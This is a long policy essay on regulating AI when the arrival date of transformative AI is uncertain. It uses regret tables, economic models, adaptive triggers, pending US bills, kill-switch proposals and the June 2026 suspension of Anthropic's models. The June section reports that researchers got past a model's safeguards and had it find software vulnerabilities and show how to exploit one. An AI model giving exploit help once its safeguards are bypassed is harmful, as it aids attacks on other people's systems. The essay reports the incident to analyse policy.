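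The economic model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is probably the closest thing to a robust analysis with numbers. In it, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1% and that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows, so Gan looks for rules that would work at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out.

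In Gan's scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Reaching the ceiling requires halving the danger about 5.8 times. At Gan's baseline productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company puts all its computing power into safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the baseline. If it is less productive, no rule can both meet the ceiling and stay within the permitted delay.

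One rule that comes close to this limit is to do only safety research at first, then develop AI along the original path. The company can do this because its computing power grows while it waits, so development later needs a smaller share. In a version that puts all spare computing power into safety, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

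Like scenario discovery, the analysis finds a condition under which a policy fails. But it varies only one unknown in a single model, whose main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. It holds the length of takeoff fixed and represents the rival only as a deadline. A full RDM study would vary all of these together.

### Who chooses the futures and the options?

Critics of these methods say that the choice of futures is arbitrary, and the regret table shows how much that choice can matter. If an analyst leaves out the last column because she considers a late arrival far-fetched, strict rules have no regret and easily rank first.

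Decision rules that count or average futures are also sensitive to how finely the analyst divides them. With equal weights, the adaptive policy has an average payoff of 4 and strict rules 2.7. If the analyst splits the first column into three, for arrivals in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and keeps the payoffs the same, strict rules average 4.8 and rank above the adaptive policy, which still averages 4.

RDM reduces this problem by searching for counter-examples across a very large and varied set of futures, including ones that each side in the dispute considers likely. Someone still has to set the limits of the search, but an official who suspects that an analyst chose the futures to suit a policy can ask for others to be added, which is easier than proving an expert's probability wrong.

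Regret also depends on which options are compared. Suppose someone adds an emergency halt that would score 20 if AI arrives by 2028, 0 if it arrives from 2029 to 2035, and −10 if it arrives later.

| Policy | AI by 2028 | AI in 2029–2035 | AI later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict now | 8 (12) | 6 (0) | −6 (12) | 12 |
| Wait | −8 (28) | 0 (6) | 6 (0) | 28 |
| Adaptive | 4 (16) | 5 (1) | 3 (3) | 16 |
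| Emergency halt | 20 (0) | 0 (6) | −10 (16) | 16 |

Under minimax regret, strict rules are now the best choice. Adding the halt reverses the choice between strict and adaptive rules, even though the halt doesn't win and the other policies' payoffs haven't changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme option that nobody intends to adopt. A defender of minimax regret can reply that the halt shows how much is at stake if AI arrives early. But that is a poor reason to switch between the two existing policies, though it does justify looking for better ones for an early arrival.

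Analysts can use models to generate the list of policy options instead of choosing it by hand. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of a climate-economy model, calculates the best policy for each, and selects the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. This makes the list harder to manipulate, but the result depends on which models the analysts include. Under decision rules that judge each policy only by its own payoffs, such as choosing the best worst case, adding or removing other options doesn't change how two policies rank against each other.

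The same climate study illustrates another objection, which is that methods meant to avoid probabilities still rely on them. The study doesn't assign probabilities to the 100 models, but it uses probabilities to average over uncertain numbers within each model. Even an analyst who uses none has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Leaving out an arrival in 2150 treats it as too unlikely to matter, and weighting all futures equally is itself a probability distribution, though not necessarily one that anybody believes.

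I think this objection is right, but it only partly weakens the case for these methods. Robalino and Lempert also ended up with probabilities, plotting how likely slow-spreading technology and severe climate damage had to be for each policy to perform best. But they could leave the question of probabilities until the end, when they knew which ones mattered and roughly how precise they had to be. In the invented AI example, if there is a 20% chance of arrival between 2029 and 2035, the adaptive policy beats strict rules whenever the chance of a later arrival is above about 26%. Two forecasters who put that later chance at 40% and 70% would both choose the adaptive policy over strict rules.

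### A rival reacts and a river does not

The most serious objection to using these methods for AI policy is that rivals may react to the policy. A foreign government may speed up its AI programme because the United States has slowed its own, whereas a river doesn't rise faster because a town has built a dike. Decision tables normally assume that the choice of policy doesn't affect which scenario comes true, and Helgeson notes that decision theorists advise people to set up their tables so that this holds. The assumption fails when a policy provokes a rival or changes when advanced AI arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly lists reactions to regulation among the features of new technologies that call for special treatment.

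The methods can account for some reactions to a policy. The producers in Robalino and Lempert's model responded to taxes and subsidies, and analysts could model AI companies in much the same way. But a rival government, unlike a power company that changes its fuel in response to a tax, may be trying to make the policy fail and may study it for weaknesses.

A second model, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), shows how a rule that appears to reduce risk when only the leading country is considered can increase it once a rival is included. In the model, whose numbers are illustrative, the leader is six months ahead. The rival initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. If the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that makes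 researchers use older AI models. Both lower the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe, but when the rival is racing, both raise the chance of a catastrophe worldwide. This is because they slow the leader late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up while AI is already very capable.

The model also shows that a policy can stop being robust while it is in force. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during an agreed pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly breaks the agreement could catch up. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Deterring a secret breach therefore takes more monitoring over time, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from cooperating. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half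 as much, but neither country would have a reason to join if it cost twice as much.

Analysts could add the rival's possible strategies, such as racing in response to a pause, copying it or cheating on it, to the list of futures. They would then have to guess what the rival's leaders want and how those leaders would interpret each American move, which may be harder than estimating the date of transformative AI. Publishing an adaptive policy also reveals its trigger to the rival. A government that knows a certain test result will bring tighter controls can keep its best model away from the test, a problem planners don't face when they monitor sea level.

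## Which measures hold up whatever the date, and how can the rest be made adjustable?

A government that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can start with no-regret measures, which are worth adopting under every timeline it considers. Timeline-contingent measures are worth adopting only if transformative AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Legislators can limit the damage from a wrong guess by writing these measures so that officials can tighten, loosen or end them as evidence comes in.

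### Jack Clark's two lists

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Jack Clark sorted the policies he might advocate into two groups. He had come to expect powerful AI within the current presidential term, but was uneasy about backing measures that make sense only if he is right.

| No regret on any timeline | Likely to be regretted if AI comes late |
|---|---|
| Outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI | Security so strict that it makes life in the laboratories unpleasant |
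| Government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy | Mandatory third-party tests before release |
| Investment in chip factories and electricity | Public warnings that dramatise a specific misuse |
| More investment in securing frontier developers | |

Clark thinks everything in the first column is useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but "almost certainly not" enough if it arrives in late 2026 or 2027. People with very different timelines can all support the first column, but that doesn't make it adequate.

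Moderate security is cheap enough to be worth having on any timeline, while extreme security is worthwhile only if the threat is close. Clark considers building the capacity to test models a no-regret measure, but not forcing companies to submit to tests. Because a single policy often has both no-regret and timeline-dependent parts, a legislator can sometimes get a no-regret version by asking for less.

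Clark feared that strict mandates would provoke a backlash, and cited the fight over SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, as a preview. State legislation since then partly supports him. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills stalled, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. But the backlash in California didn't last, and a defeated mandate can evidently return once the danger looks closer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a report he had commissioned recommended in November 2026 giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap how far AI improves itself.

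### Are the robust measures really free of regret?

Sarma and colleagues make a similar division in their review for RAND. Their robust investments include technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. Their two examples of timeline-contingent strategies are aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume that AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it isn't. Clark's lists contain no measure like the second, which would fail if AI arrived early.

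A measure can be useful on every timeline but not worth adopting on all of them. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. Some also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook.

| Measure | If transformative AI is two years away | Easily overlooked cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Useful where evaluators already have access | Tests wear out, and evaluators may depend on the companies they test |
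| Economic monitoring | Detects effects only after they begin | Achieves little unless programmes to respond already exist |
| Chip factories and power plants | Most new ones open too late | More computing power may bring the danger forward |
| Moderate laboratory security | Useful within months | Slows some research |
| Government expertise | A small team helps, a large one takes years to build | Takes specialists away from other safety work |
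| Tracking and forecasting | Useful if updates are frequent | Forecasts of imminent AGI can intensify the race |
| International forums | Can pass on warnings | Governments may mistake meetings for protection |

Evaluation is a recurring cost because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was hard for GPT-3, which scored about 43% in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and newer models had similar scores near the top. GPT-4 could also guess missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Benchmarks can also lack independence from the companies they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. A government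 that founds a testing centre therefore has to keep paying for new tests and for staff who don't need the industry's money. The expense is probably still worth it on any timeline, since almost every other measure relies on knowing what the models can do.

Economic monitoring works on any timeline only if governments also prepare support for workers in advance. Sarma and colleagues think governments can time this support by watching job losses and wages instead of forecasting AI. But improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for layoffs before starting that work will leave people unprotected.

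Subsidies for chip factories are the weakest candidate for a measure that holds up whatever the date. Factories take so long to build that a subsidy granted today would be wasted if transformative AI arrived in 2028. Over a longer period the investment increases computing power, but people who want more time for safety research would count that as a loss. Sarma and colleagues want support for innovation to continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting wastes money and lets rivals get ahead. That advice holds whatever the date for someone who mainly wants American leadership, though someone who wants AI to slow down might reject it on every timeline.

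### Five ways to make a measure adjustable

An if-then commitment ties a response to a trigger in advance. In Xavier's version, the trigger can be a new capability, a pattern of incidents or a sign of misuse, and the response can be tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Agreeing on the response beforehand saves time later. It also makes the decision fairer, because nobody yet knows which company the rule will apply to first.

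Scheduled reviews happen whether or not a trigger has fired, so they can catch dangers that nobody thought to set a trigger for. Xavier suggests reviewing the rules every three or six months, along with near misses and changes in how much work AI does unsupervised. The interval matters when AI is improving quickly. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by about 35% between quarterly reviews, 80% between half-yearly ones and 230% between yearly ones.

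A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This limits the harm from a strict rule that turns out to be premature, but it gives much less protection when the law removes rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The states would lose little by waiting three years if transformative AI is 15 years away, but if it is two years away, the override would last through the whole period in which state laws could have mattered.

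A standby power lets officials act in an emergency but imposes few duties until then, so it appeals to people who disagree about timelines. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

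Legislators can also combine a standby power with a time limit. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a draft federal bill linked to Anthropic would let courts halt a model for 45 days. The draft uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations and a revenue test of $500 million. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now, and could forestall stronger laws later.

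A few measures, such as waiting periods for new models, adjust without any of these mechanisms, but someone has to keep correcting a fixed compute threshold.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists use the term "option value" for what a decision-maker gains by staying free to choose later, when more is known. In an example with invented numbers, a strict testing rule would be worth +10 if AI comes early and −8 if it comes late. The government thinks the two cases are equally likely and expects to know which is true in a year. Delaying the rule by a year would reduce its value in the early case from +10 to +7, and having the rule for only that year would be worth −2 in the late case.

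| Choice now | AI early | AI late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Adopt it for a year, then decide | 10 | −2 | 4 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule here, even though the permanent rule does more good than harm on average. A reversible rule is better still, because it protects people during the year spent learning and can be ended with little loss if AI arrives late. The adaptive policy that did well under minimax regret has the same advantage.

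The ranking depends on three assumptions. The first is that the government would repeal the rule. If it did so only half the time, the trial's average result in the late case would fall from −2 to −5 and its expected value to 2.5, which is lower than the expected value of waiting. Clark's description of policy as a ratchet suggests that failure to repeal is a serious risk. A sunset clause reduces that risk by making repeal the default, but then a divided legislature might let a good rule lapse just as AI becomes dangerous.

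The argument also assumes that the year brings useful evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter. If the government is just as unsure a year from now, it will face even odds of gaining 7 or losing 8 and should reject the rule. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and even the permanent rule would have been better.

Finally, waiting has to be reversible too. If AI is so close that a year's delay destroys 9 of the 10 units of benefit, the expected value of waiting drops to 0.5, again below that of the permanent rule. Some losses from delay are permanent, since a company may publish a model's weights while officials gather evidence, and no later law can recall them. Before choosing to wait, a government should list what it will no longer be able to do after a year, just as it would before adopting a rule that is hard to repeal.

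### How close are RAND's two triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of concrete triggers. The first is AI systems showing that they can complete multiweek software engineering projects on their own, and the second is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind long-timeline plans.

When the first trigger fires depends on the success rate it requires. If METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 has continued, AI can now complete tasks that take a person about 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. Reaching two weeks of full-time work, or 80 hours, would take 2.3 more doublings. At the old pace, that is about 16 months, which gives the spring of 2028. A government might reasonably want an 80% success rate before it changes course. Clark's newsletter reported METR's 2025 finding that task lengths were about five times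 shorter at that rate. If that ratio still holds, the trigger would fire in the summer of 2029.

On a looser reading, the trigger fired last June. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. The same job would have taken a team of engineers more than two months, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). But converting code is unusually repetitive and easy to check, and one success doesn't show how often the model would fail. Three readings of one phrase give dates three years apart. A usable trigger would have to specify the kind of project, the success rate and who runs the test.

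The second trigger is probably closer, but outsiders can't tell how close. METR tentatively attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, which doesn't show that AI does 80% of the research, or even half. Hashim and colleagues describe similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI in November. Neither company has published a share comparable to RAND's 50%.

Even with full access, an inspector would struggle to calculate the share of research done by AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding takes up 40% of researchers' hours, and AI does 90% of the coding and 20% of everything else. AI then does 36% + 12% = 48% of the research, which is below a 50% threshold. If AI does 30% of everything else, the total is 54%, which is above it. The result depends on how much AI is judged to contribute to vague tasks such as choosing experiments, and the people best placed to judge that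 work for companies that might prefer to stay below the threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories start recording automation in a standard form, but expect them to be reluctant to do so alone.

Sarma and colleagues are also sceptical that "trip wires" should trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and won users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore value indicators as a way to organise regular assessments rather than to commit governments to a response.

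This history is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems. No law attached consequences to a model's passing the bar exam, so the episode shows only that governments ignore milestones they never promised to act on. The evidence of faster AI research in November 2026 did have political effects. Hashim and colleagues report that a growing number of members of Congress are calling for bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successor. No law has followed yet, and a threshold written in 2025 might not have captured the evidence that alarmed them. A reasonable compromise is to let a trigger automatically start a modest step, such as an inspection or a two-week review, and leave the larger decision to people.

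### The bills before Congress

A trigger is useful only if the response can begin soon enough after it fires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

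| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November, and the bill is still a discussion draft. Companies would have to meet government safety standards both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require them to keep a specified level of human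 oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

But most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, which would be very fast, they would take effect in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027, and Paul Christiano, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. On those forecasts, most of the act would take effect too late. On Toby Ord's median forecast of 2038, the measures would have been in force for almost ten years, and 18 months would be a sensible time to spend writing good rules.

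If AI meets RAND's first trigger, handling two-week projects, in the spring of 2028, the delay means Congress would have had to pass the act by about October 2026 for it to be fully in force by then. If Congress waited for the trigger before legislating, the rules would not be fully in force until late 2029 at the earliest.

The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, without waiting for the rest of the act to take effect. For a year and a half, the government could stop a model but might have few evaluators inside the companies to tell it when to do so. It could miss a danger, or halt a harmless model because of a rumour.

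Writing a shorter deadline into the bill wouldn't necessarily help. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that its duties have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. The most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The same problem could delay any of the three bills. The measures on Clark's first list are therefore useful beyond their direct benefits. If governments pay now for test methods and trained evaluators, the stricter rules on his second list will take less time to put into effect, so governments can wait longer before deciding whether to adopt them.

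Other authorities may move faster. Hashim and colleagues think the states are the best hope for quick action, and California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work in January on the recommendations of Newsom's report. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The executive branch can act within weeks, but its speed was also the problem in June.

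### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners in cyber defence could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that within about 24 hours the Commerce Department had imposed the licence requirement for foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everybody.

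The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

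On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again, but didn't mention any change for Fable in its letter (Fortune, 2026). By then the defenders had spent two weeks without a tool meant for them because of a flaw in a different product's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

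Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with an improved filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the danger look small, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. But even if the government was right about the danger, it had no prepared response between doing nothing and a licence requirement that shut the models down worldwide. The government relied on export law that may not apply, since a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks.

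There was also no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed scoring such flaws on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little work an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A government could attach a response to each level of severity, as in the illustrative version below.

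| What the flaw allows | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that weaker public models can't do | Notice to the developer and a deadline for a fix | When the fix passes a test |
| One new dangerous task | The developer blocks all similar requests | When the fix passes a test |
| Many new dangerous tasks | Only vetted users keep access | After 14 days, unless officials renew it |
| Attacks already under way on power grids or banks | Full suspension | After 45 days, unless a court renews it |

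On Anthropic's account, the June flaw belongs in the first row. Officials might have placed it higher, but the disagreement would then have been about a specific question that CAISI's researchers could test. The steps could stay the same whether AI progress sped up or stalled, because they depend on what a flaw allows rather than on a forecast.

Any such system gives officials a power they could abuse. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models, and some people saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers. He replies that the danger of political interference exists even without such an agency, since the government shut down two models without one. He would add safeguards against capture by the industry, a proper budget and eventual recognition of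 allies' reviews. All of that takes time to build, so on a short timeline the government may have to respond to the next such finding with the tools it used in June.
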